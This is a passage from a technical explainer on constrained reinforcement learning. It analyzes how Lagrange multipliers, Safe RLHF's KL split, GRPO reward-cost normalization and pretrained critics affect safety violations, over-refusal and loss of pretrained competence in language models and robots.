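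Fewer violations sometimes came with lower reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding disturbance rejection to an existing Lagrangian method called RCPO cut the final reward from about 2,297 to 1,642. Average cost fell from 15 to 10, but both values were well below the limit of 25, so the reduction wasn't needed. The result suggests only weakly that the modified method was too cautious, because there were just three runs per method and the spread was large.

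A test with injected noise on a swimming robot supports the same conclusion. At a medium noise level, average reward during training fell by more than half, from 35.7 to 16.2, and average cost fell to 8, about a third of the limit. Zhang and colleagues present the low violation rate as a sign of robustness, but it came with this loss of reward. On Hopper, by contrast, disturbance rejection earned less reward than PID during training but produced final policies with higher reward and lower cost.

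Errors in predicted cost can disturb the multiplier too. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, studied robot policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Inaccurate cost estimates made the multiplier fluctuate or drift. They replaced the plain penalty with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared term. The effective weight on predicted cost $Q_C$ is then

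$$\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(Q_C-d)\},$$

where $\rho$ is now a fixed strength chosen by the developer. The current violation enters directly, much as in the proportional term of a PID controller. With a multiplier of 10, a limit of 20 and $\rho=1$, the penalty disappears for any action with a predicted cost below 10, so a leftover multiplier cannot push the policy to be even safer there. The new objective gave a steadier multiplier and reached the limit sooner. Adding the same term to a conventional policy brought no consistent improvement, and the method assumes that the threshold is feasible.

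Another option is to give each state its own multiplier, so that danger in one state does not lead to penalties in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a network that predicts these multipliers may also penalize safe states near a hazard. The paper adds an augmented term to stabilize the network's training.

### How Safe RLHF protects the KL penalty

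In the textbook objective for a language model, $r-\lambda c$ is combined with a KL penalty of fixed weight $\beta$. Increasing the multiplier $\lambda$ therefore also makes the cost term far outweigh the KL penalty.

Dai and colleagues avoid this by splitting the KL penalty in two. They subtract half from the reward and add half to the cost:

$$\hat r=r-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad \hat c=c+\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

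Then they combine the two and divide by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{\hat r-\lambda\hat c}{1+\lambda}=\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The multiplier cancels out of the KL term, so that term's weight stays at $\beta/2$ however high the multiplier goes. Stooke and colleagues also divide by $1+\lambda$, but they divide the whole objective, which changes the size of the updates without changing the best policy. Safe RLHF's version does change the best policy, because the division shrinks the reward and cost terms while the KL penalty keeps its full weight.

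The next table shows how much a one-point difference in reward or cost shifts the log-odds between two responses in the exact solution, with $\beta=0.1$ as in Safe RLHF:

| Multiplier | Textbook: reward | Textbook: cost | Safe RLHF: reward | Safe RLHF: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 19.8 |

As the multiplier grows, the influence of cost has no upper bound in the textbook form, but in Safe RLHF it never exceeds 20 per point. The influence of reward in Safe RLHF, however, shrinks toward zero. A model trained with a very high multiplier is therefore shaped mostly by the reference policy and the cost model, and retains little of what it learned from the reward model.

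The three-response example, with its KL weight of 1 and threshold of −0.9, shows what this means for refusals:

| | Multiplier | Harmful answer | Safe helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook form | 1.85 | 5% | 83% | 12% |
| Safe RLHF form | 6.3 | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Safe RLHF form, multiplier growing without limit | ∞ | 3% | 73% | 24% |

At the same rate of harm, the Safe RLHF form refuses more often. In the last row, a helpful answer is three times as likely as a refusal, the same ratio as in the reference policy, so the policy keeps the pretrained preference but loses the improvement from the reward. The same row shows that the Safe RLHF form can't bring harmful answers below about 2.7%, so it can't meet a threshold lower than that. The textbook form can reach any rate above zero with a large enough multiplier.

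This limit also reduces the damage from a wrong cost score. When the helpful answer is scored at −0.2, refusals never exceed about 58%, whereas the textbook form needed 88% to meet the threshold. The measured cost stays above the threshold, so the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely, but the policy hardly changes once the multiplier is large.

The protection is much weaker at the KL weight Safe RLHF used, $\beta=0.1$. The same error of 0.8 can then shift the odds by a factor of $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million. A constant KL weight only helps if it is large enough for the scale of the cost scores.

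Safe RLHF also updates its multiplier differently from the textbook:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

A higher multiplier therefore changes faster in both directions. With a step size of 0.01 and a cost two points above the threshold, the ordinary update takes 450 steps to go from 1 to 10, while this one takes about 46. With a cost two points below the threshold, it returns from 10 to 1 in about 44 steps instead of 450. The faster return gives the policy less time to unlearn useful behavior. However, a persistent violation is more dangerous, because six more steps at the same excess would take the multiplier from 10 to above 200.

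### Choosing the settings and reading the plots

Before training starts, the developer should check whether the model can meet the threshold with behavior it already has. One way is to sample several responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, score them with the cost model, and average the lowest score for each prompt. If that average is above the threshold, the model probably can't meet it. The developer should then repeat the calculation, counting only helpful answers on prompts that are safe to answer. If the average meets the threshold only when refusals are included, training will probably produce refusals. For a robot, the equivalent is to compare the cost of the pretrained policy's safest successful attempts with the cost of standing still.

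The same samples can supply the initial multiplier through the dual function, as in Huang and colleagues' method. Starting close to the right value avoids a long early constraint violation and the overshoot that follows it. Dai and colleagues started the multiplier at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds, and Zhang and colleagues started it at 0.001. A multiplier updated through its logarithm can't start at zero, because it would stay at zero.

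The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic trade-off in choosing the step size: a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. When costs are non-negative, the ordinary update needs at least $\lambda/(\alpha d)$ steps to bring a multiplier of $\lambda$ back to zero, so a developer can calculate in advance the minimum time a leftover penalty would last. If that is a large part of the planned run, the developer should add a proportional term or reconsider the limit before raising the step size.

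A cap keeps the multiplier from growing indefinitely, but it has to be low enough to matter. The PID and disturbance-rejection runs of Zhang and colleagues had a cap of 100, at which reward has only 1% of the weight. For a language model trained with the textbook objective, the gap in cost between refusals and helpful answers on safe prompts can be used to choose a better value. If refusals score 0.05 lower on average and the KL weight is 0.1, a cap of 4.6 keeps the resulting shift in the odds of refusal below a factor of ten. With PID control, the cap must also apply to the integral. Otherwise the integral can keep growing while the multiplier is at its cap, a problem engineers call *windup*, and the multiplier will stay at the cap long after the violation has ended.

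If the multiplier reaches its cap and the policy still misses the threshold, raising the cap would bring back the risk of destroying pretrained behavior. The developer should instead look at the responses that still score badly and decide whether the problem lies in the policy, the cost model or the threshold.

During training, the most useful plot shows the multiplier and the measured cost on the same time axis. Dai and colleagues published one for the first round of Safe RLHF, and the software library released by Ji and colleagues logs the multiplier and the separate PID terms. Several patterns are worth looking for:

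| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier repeatedly peaks after the cost does | The running total lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term |
| Cost levels off above the limit while the multiplier keeps rising | The threshold is out of reach | Check the cost model, then loosen the threshold |
| Cost is well below the limit but the multiplier is still high | A penalty is left over from an earlier violation | Lower the multiplier and test an earlier checkpoint |
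| The multiplier jumps between extremes | The step size is too large or the cost estimate too noisy | Use smaller steps or more samples |
| The multiplier stays near zero | The constraint has little effect | Look for another cause of lost competence |

Safe RLHF estimates cost with a moving average, which reduces noise but can hide some of these patterns and further delays the multiplier's response, so the developer should plot the raw cost as well. Plotting the refusal rate on safe prompts, or a robot's task success, alongside it shows whether competence fell while the multiplier was high and whether it recovered afterward.

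## Combining reward and cost when scores are normalized

A plot of the multiplier is useful only if a higher multiplier puts more pressure on the model to reduce cost. This isn't always true with GRPO, one of the most common algorithms for training language models.

### How GRPO scores a response

The DeepSeekMath paper introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. GRPO has no critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them, and gives each response an *advantage*:

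$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the group mean approximates what a critic would predict, and dividing by $\sigma_r$ puts prompts with different score ranges on the same scale.

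With a single score, the division mainly changes how much each prompt counts. With a reward and a cost, the result also depends on whether the developer combines them before or after normalizing.

### Adding first, and normalizing first

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice. Its weights on reward and cost, $w_R$ and $w_C$, sum to 1, so an ordinary multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to $w_C=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The obvious method is to compute $S_i=w_RR_i-w_CC_i$ for each response and normalize the result.

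Let $Z_{R,i}$ be the reward after its own normalization, so that $R_i-\bar R=\sigma_R Z_{R,i}$, and define $Z_{C,i}$ in the same way for cost. Substituting both into the advantage gives

$$A_i=\frac{w_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i}\;-\;\frac{w_C\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{C,i}.$$

The effective weight of each signal is therefore its chosen weight times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and a group of four responses has these scores:

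| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1.33 | −1.37 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | −0.48 | −0.10 |

The standard deviation is 0.071 for the rewards, 0.5 for the costs and 0.105 for the weighted sum. The effective weights are then about 0.61 for reward and 0.48 for cost, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1 instead of the 9 to 1 the developer chose. The effective ratio also differs from prompt to prompt and shifts during training as the responses change.

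The repair is to normalize each signal before combining them:

$$A_i=w_R\,Z_{R,i}-w_C\,Z_{C,i}.$$

Now the ratio is 9 to 1 in every group where both signals vary. Responses 2 and 4 differ only in cost. Their advantages are 0.95 apart when the developer adds the two signals first, but only 0.20 apart after the repair.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the repair does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, in which one unit of cost offsets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 units of reward. Adding reward and cost before normalizing keeps this tradeoff within a group, because this divides both by the same number. After the repair, one unit of cost in this group offsets only 0.016 units of reward, about a seventh as much. The 9 to 1 ratio is therefore right only if the developer meant it to apply to standard deviations rather than raw scores. The multiplier update still compares the raw violation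 rate with the threshold, so it can compensate by raising the cost weight.

### When the multiplier cancels

Adding reward and cost before normalizing does the most damage in groups where only one signal varies. Suppose a model writes four equally helpful and harmless answers to a medical question, and the cost model's scores for them differ by a few hundredths. Normalization removes the reward, which is the same for every answer, and the advantage is $-Z_{C,i}$ for any positive cost weight because $w_C$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Training then pushes at full strength toward whichever answer scored lowest, perhaps the vaguest one, and cutting the multiplier tenfold would not weaken that push. Normalizing each signal before adding also exaggerates these small differences, but it multiplies them by $w_C$.

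*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how destructive this can be in language-model agents trained on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Agents received a reward of 10 for finishing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When all four attempts in a group failed, the bonus could dominate the advantage. At bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less, while their predictions became almost perfect. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents performed as well as those trained without the bonus. The same algebra applies to a small cost term, although the bonus in this experiment was unrelated to harm.

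The cancellation can also make a constraint too weak. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. On harmful prompts, the reward was $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the response gives real help with the request. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ gives $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and normalizing removes the factor $1+\lambda$.

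In Han's runs that added reward and cost before normalizing, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model still gave harmful answers to 10.2% of adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% after GRPO without a constraint. Loosening the threshold would not address the cause, even though a plot of these runs makes the threshold look out of reach.

Normalizing reward and cost separately before combining them cut the rate of harmful answers to 4.8%. Accuracy on MMBench, a test of general ability with images, stayed within about two points of the starting model's 79.0%. The model refused 4.0% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% after GRPO without a constraint, though this test had only 100 requests. These runs also used calibrated harm scores. With the original scores, which greatly overstated how often the model refused, the same method cut the rate of harmful answers only to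 7.6%.

### A gridworld and a driving model

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two methods in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The constraints allowed each kind of violation 1% of the time. When the researchers added reward and cost before normalizing, violations fell to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers. When they normalized reward and cost separately, violations rose toward the 1% limit as the multipliers adjusted, and results varied less between runs.

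An agent that doesn't use its full allowance may be giving up reward to be safer than required. In a version that allowed low battery 10% of the time, the agent trained by adding reward and cost before normalizing often failed to reach the goal. This shows excess caution, but the experiment couldn't test for loss of pretrained competence because the agents started from random weights.

The driving experiment did start from a capable model. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text on recorded human driving, including about 92,000 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. The reward combined progress along the route with comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. Three constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction,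 each 99% of the time.

For comparison, some runs put fixed weights on the same signals and had no thresholds. Another used PPO-Lagrangian, which applies the same constraints but trains a critic. The table gives results for Stage 1 of the test, which uses real scenes:

| Training | Distance from human trajectory | Route progress | Drivable-area compliance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.54 | 0.836 | 0.789 | 0.651 |
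| GRPO, equal fixed weights, added first | 9.05 | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.445 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights, normalized first | 3.50 | 0.890 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.56 | 0.721 | 0.891 | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 3.34 | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 3.36 | 0.796 | 0.928 | 0.774 |

Distance here is the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's over four seconds. Because the starting model had learned from human driving, distance also roughly measures how far reinforcement learning moved the model from its starting point. Unconstrained training with equal weights more than tripled the distance. It also increased progress, but the car left the drivable area far more often, so the extra progress hardly reflects better driving.

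The constraints kept the model much closer to human driving, but progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796 with Constrained GRPO and to 0.721 with PPO-Lagrangian. Staying on the road may justify some of that drop, but the experiment doesn't separate necessary caution from excess caution.

The repair improved compliance with the rules and reduced progress, but both versions of Constrained GRPO ended up about equally far from human driving. Hand-tuned fixed weights, with most of the weight on staying within the drivable area, also kept the distance to 3.50 without any threshold. With those same weights, adding the scores before normalizing them gave a distance of 8.51. A model can therefore stay close to human driving without an adaptive multiplier, although the multiplier spares the developer from finding good weights by hand.

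The training plots show that the multiplier lost its effect in the constrained run that added reward and cost before normalizing. The weight on the drivable-area constraint rose almost to 1 and the weight on reward fell almost to zero, but progress kept increasing for much of training. This probably happened because in many groups all the plans obeyed the rules equally well, so only the reward varied and normalization canceled its small weight. When reward and cost were normalized separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as the reward weight did.

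Stage 2 of the test uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a bad position and has to correct its course. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.536 overall in this stage, and the repaired Constrained GRPO scored 0.516. Both improved on the starting model's 0.444.

### Mathematics with a reward for brevity

The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward favored short reasoning, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and a valid integer, so competence was itself a constraint. The threshold for correctness was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on model size.

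Girgis and colleagues also tested a method from NVIDIA. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward within its group, add the results using fixed weights, and then normalize again across the whole training batch. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
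| Constrained GRPO, added first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

At 7B, adding reward and cost before normalizing produced answers averaging 120 tokens, compared with 257 after the repair, and accuracy was more than 15 points lower. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than the repaired method, but its answers averaged 328 tokens and it needed a critic. Girgis and colleagues don't report scores for the starting models, so the results show which methods lost less accuracy when shortening answers, but not whether any method kept all of the original ability.

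### Other evidence on separate normalization

The same idea had already appeared outside constrained training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that when reward signals are uncorrelated, GRPO's advantage correlates with each reward in proportion to that reward's standard deviation. They then trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese, and one of its simple English sentences scored 0.99 for readability.

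An automated judge preferred this model's output to the starting model's 35.6% of the time. Normalizing the rewards separately raised this to 68.8%. Removing the division but keeping the rewards combined raised it to only 42.6%, because a more variable signal can also dominate a plain sum.

Liu and colleagues measured pretrained competence directly. They trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, a limit that most of the models' answers to AIME competition problems had exceeded. Accuracy on those problems fell in every case:

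| Model | Before training | GRPO, added first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

The losses were smaller with GDPO each time, but the Qwen model still lost almost seven points. Halving the weight on length had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised the 7B model to 57.7%, above its starting score, although 12.3% of its answers still exceeded the limit.

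Other results are less favorable. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained two Qwen base models on mathematics with a length limit:

| Average accuracy | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Added first | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Normalized first | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |

Separate normalization brought no benefit here, and GDPO cut accuracy by about half while making nearly every answer short enough. GDPO differs from the method in the row above it mainly in the extra batch-wide step, so that step or its implementation may have caused the drop. In the same paper's tool-use tests, separate normalization beat adding the scores before normalizing with a 3B model but left a 7B model less accurate than before training.

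### Choosing how to normalize

Normalizing reward and cost separately exaggerates rare events. If one response in a group of 16 is harmful and the cost is binary, the harmful response gets a normalized cost of 3.9. If half the group is harmful, each harmful response gets 1. *TRiMS* (2026) describes this problem for rare correct answers and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Han tried dividing the combined score by the batch-wide standard deviation, but the constraint then had little effect on harm.

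Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO's is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. Skipping the division therefore reduces the influence of prompts where nearly all responses get the same reward. It also avoids a source of noise, since *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small standard deviation makes the update less reliable.

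Skipping the division also preserves the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the group of four, dividing by 0.105 makes the combined signal 9.5 times as strong but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which is like cutting the KL weight to about a tenth for that update. Han's results fit this reasoning. Without the division, 6.1% of answers were harmful instead of 4.8%, but the KL divergence from the reference policy was only about half as large. For robots, *SafeDojo* instead normalizes reward and cost separately and sets the KL weight to zero. It relies on GRPO's clipping, which limits the change in each update but not the total drift from the pretrained policy.

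When Liu and colleagues skipped the division on a tool-calling task, the model never learned the required format and scored 0% on it, perhaps because the format reward had a much smaller range than the correctness reward. A developer who skips the division should therefore put reward and cost on comparable scales first.

Whichever method the developer chooses, the training log should include the standard deviations of reward and cost within each group. If the code adds reward and cost before normalizing, each signal's effective weight is proportional to its chosen weight times its standard deviation, so the developer can check the effective ratio against the intended one. The developer should also count the groups for safe prompts in which rewards are equal and costs differ by less than the cost model's usual error. Leaving the cost term out of those groups would keep noise in the cost model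 from training the policy toward vaguer answers.

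## Starting from pretrained value estimates in control tasks

GRPO works without a critic, but many pretrained robot policies come with two, one for reward and one for cost. If these critics are wrong, they can ruin a good policy within the first few updates.

The critics come from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and never acts itself. *Online fine-tuning* then lets the robot act and learn from the results. The reward critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. A common online method, SAC-Lagrangian, adjusts the policy in each state to maximize

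$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)-\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\big],$$

where the last term rewards randomness with strength $\tau$. This objective has no KL penalty toward the pretrained policy, which affects training only through its starting weights, its critics and the data it collects. If the critics favor worse actions, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back.

### Direct fine-tuning on simulated robots

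Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, tested this on ten simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 20 per attempt. They pretrained each policy with CPQ, an offline method that respects a cost limit, and fine-tuned it with SAC-Lagrangian. Direct fine-tuning used the inherited critics unchanged. The team's own method, Marvel, corrects them first. The table shows return (total reward per attempt) and cost for five of the tasks:

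| Task | Pretrained | Direct, early | Direct, end | From scratch, end | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
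| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1695.9 / 180.5 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |

"Early" means after 100 policy updates and "end" after 500, except on HalfCheetah, where they mean 800 and 4,000.

On BallCircle, the pretrained policy already met the cost limit, so the constraint didn't require any loss of return. Direct fine-tuning still cut return by two-thirds and used none of the cost allowance, so the policy was clearly more cautious than it needed to be. After 500 updates, it was barely better than at the start and worse than a policy trained from random weights.

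In CarCircle, return fell and cost rose to five times its starting value, which excess caution can't explain. The policy finished with about half its original return and a cost still above the limit. In HalfCheetah, direct fine-tuning first exceeded the limit ninefold, but it ended within the limit and with far more return than the pretrained policy had. The offline method also matters. After pretraining on BallCircle with BEAR-Lagrangian instead, direct fine-tuning raised return from 394.0 to 440.2 but left the cost at 100.

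These runs were short: Chen and colleagues used 120,000 interactions on BallCircle, and they mention that a standard software library used 1.5 million to train the from-scratch method there. A longer run from scratch would probably have done better. They also didn't fine-tune the same policies without a constraint, so the results don't show how much of each loss the constraint caused.

### Critics that rank actions wrongly

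An offline policy can't try an action to see what happens. If its critic overrates an action that is missing from the recordings, the policy will learn to choose it, and no new data will correct the mistake. Offline methods therefore make unfamiliar actions look bad on purpose. CPQ generates such actions with a separate network and trains the cost critic to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big)^2\Big]-\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

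The first term fits the recorded costs. In it, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The second term raises the predicted cost of the unfamiliar actions, which are drawn from $\nu$, and $\psi$ sets how strongly it does so. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes an offline method that also lowers the predicted reward of unfamiliar actions.

Most recorded actions have no cost, so the critic learns to predict almost zero cost for familiar actions. The resulting gap in predicted cost between familiar and unfamiliar actions need not reflect any danger. It has the same effect as a cost model that assigns refusals a lower cost than helpful answers, with $\tau$ in place of the KL weight. At a multiplier of 0.65 and $\tau=0.1$, a gap of 1 raises the odds of the familiar action by a factor of about 665. The robot then rarely tries the actions that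 would correct the critic's predictions.

In CPQ, errors in the cost critic also spread to the reward critic, which counts future reward only if the next action's predicted cost is below the limit. If the cost critic wrongly puts a safe action above the limit, the reward critic counts no reward after it.

To measure the errors, Chen and colleagues ran the pretrained policy from many combinations of state and first action, then compared the actual returns and costs with the critics' predictions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the combinations in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the results before and after Marvel's correction:

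| Critic and starting points | BallCircle before | After | CarRun before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the recordings | −0.39 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Reward, random | −0.24 | 0.57 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Cost, from the recordings | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Cost, random | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Seven of the eight correlations were negative before the correction. The reward critics were wrong even about situations in their own training data, so pessimism about unfamiliar actions was not the only problem. A weakness of the measure is that it compares state-action combinations across different states, while a policy update depends on how the critic ranks actions within one state.

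### A multiplier from the wrong problem

The multiplier from offline training can be just as misleading. On BallCircle, BEAR-Lagrangian ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online fine-tuning needed about 0.65. At 1,500, a thousandth of a unit of predicted cost outweighs a unit of predicted reward. The right multiplier depends on the scale of both critics, and the inherited multiplier also reflects the penalties and update history of offline training. CPQ's policy update has no multiplier to reuse because it filters out actions with a high predicted cost instead of weighting the cost.

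Starting the multiplier at zero causes the opposite problem. With corrected critics and ordinary dual ascent, it allowed large violations and slowed learning, while a hand-picked starting value kept the cost under control. But someone has to find that value, and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing a fixed multiplier would typically require trying the policy in its environment. In one of its drone tests, the cost ranged from zero to 18 times the limit depending on the fixed setting.

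### Correcting the critics, then controlling the multiplier

Marvel starts with a step called *value pre-alignment*, which re-evaluates the pretrained policy on the offline data before the robot takes any new action. The policy stays frozen. For each recorded step, the method samples the action $a'$ that the frozen policy $\pi_0$ would take in the next state and computes a target:

$$y=r+\gamma\big(Q(s',a')-\tau_0\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big).$$

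It then moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $y$, and repeats this over many batches so that information about later rewards spreads back to earlier steps. The cost critic's update is the same, but with $c$ in place of $r$ and its own weight in place of $\tau_0$. Neither update penalizes unfamiliar actions.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error after $K$ rounds, averaged over the situations that the pretrained policy visits:

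$$\|Q_K-Q^{\pi_0}\|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K\,\|Q_0-Q^{\pi_0}\|.$$

The second term is the remaining inherited error. With a discount factor of 0.99, it falls to 0.7% of its original size after 500 rounds. The first term depends on the fitting error $\epsilon$ and on $C$, which limits how much more often the policy visits any situation than the recordings do. If the policy often visits situations missing from the recordings, the bound is useless. The bound also doesn't cover situations that the policy never visits, which is consistent with the poor correlations for random starting points on CarRun.

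The logarithm in the target raises the estimates of both reward and cost where the policy is uncertain. Chen and colleagues want optimistic reward estimates because they encourage the robot to explore beyond the recordings, but this optimism also causes a spike in cost early in fine-tuning.

Marvel's second step is meant to bring that cost down quickly. It updates the multiplier with a PID controller whose weights change during training. If $\bar c$ is the recent average cost and $d$ the limit, the proportional and integral weights both follow

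$$K\leftarrow K\Big(1+\kappa\,\frac{\bar c-d}{\bar c}\Big),$$

within bounds of a tenth and ten times their starting values. With $\kappa=0.1$ and a limit of 20, an average cost of 40 raises the weights by 5% per update, and an average cost of 10 lowers them by 10%. The derivative weight grows when the cost fluctuates.

This rule can prolong excess caution. Marvel multiplies each violation by the integral weight before adding it to the running total, so lowering the weight later leaves the accumulated penalty in place and makes it fall more slowly. At the minimum weight, the integral takes ten times as long to fall as at the starting weight. Even with adaptive control, a developer should therefore watch for a high multiplier while the cost is well below the limit.

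### Which correction mattered

With adaptive control but no value pre-alignment, learning looked much like direct fine-tuning. Starting ordinary dual ascent at a hand-picked multiplier helped somewhat, but return still fell well short of Marvel's. With pre-alignment and ordinary dual ascent, the cost took much longer to fall. The critics were therefore the main problem, and the multiplier made recovery slower and less safe.

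This evidence also resolves a contradiction in the paper. The main text says that every baseline used adaptive control, but an appendix says that direct fine-tuning did not. Adding adaptive control alone made little difference.

A further test on BallCircle varied the pre-alignment itself. All five versions used adaptive control during fine-tuning:

| What pre-alignment corrected | Final return | Final cost |
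|---|---|---|
| Both critics, with the randomness term | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both critics, without the randomness term | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Cost critic only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Both critics, starting from random weights | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Correcting the reward critic alone more than doubled the pretrained policy's return of 166.0, while correcting the cost critic alone left the return far below that. Most of the damage on this task therefore came from wrong reward estimates, even though the policy seemed to avoid cost too much. The constraint may still have contributed, because CPQ ignores reward after actions with a high predicted cost. On CarRun, however, correcting only the reward critic raised the cost sharply above the limit.

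### Policy collapse without a constraint

Pretrained robot policies can also fail even when fine-tuning has no safety constraint. In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023) pretrained policies for four simulated walking and running robots with a method that keeps each policy close to the recorded actions, then removed that restriction for online fine-tuning. On some datasets, performance dropped sharply as soon as fine-tuning began, a failure known as *policy collapse*.

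The collapse was attributed to a critic that overestimated the value of new states. The policy moved toward actions the critic overrated, and its performance fell before new data could correct the estimates. The drop was larger when the recordings were less varied. Performance usually recovered, and after 200,000 steps the unrestricted method did about as well as the restricted one, or better.

One remedy was itself a constraint with a multiplier, which limited how far the policy's actions could move from those of a slowly updated copy. It made training more stable and helped protect pretrained competence, but it didn't always prevent collapse.

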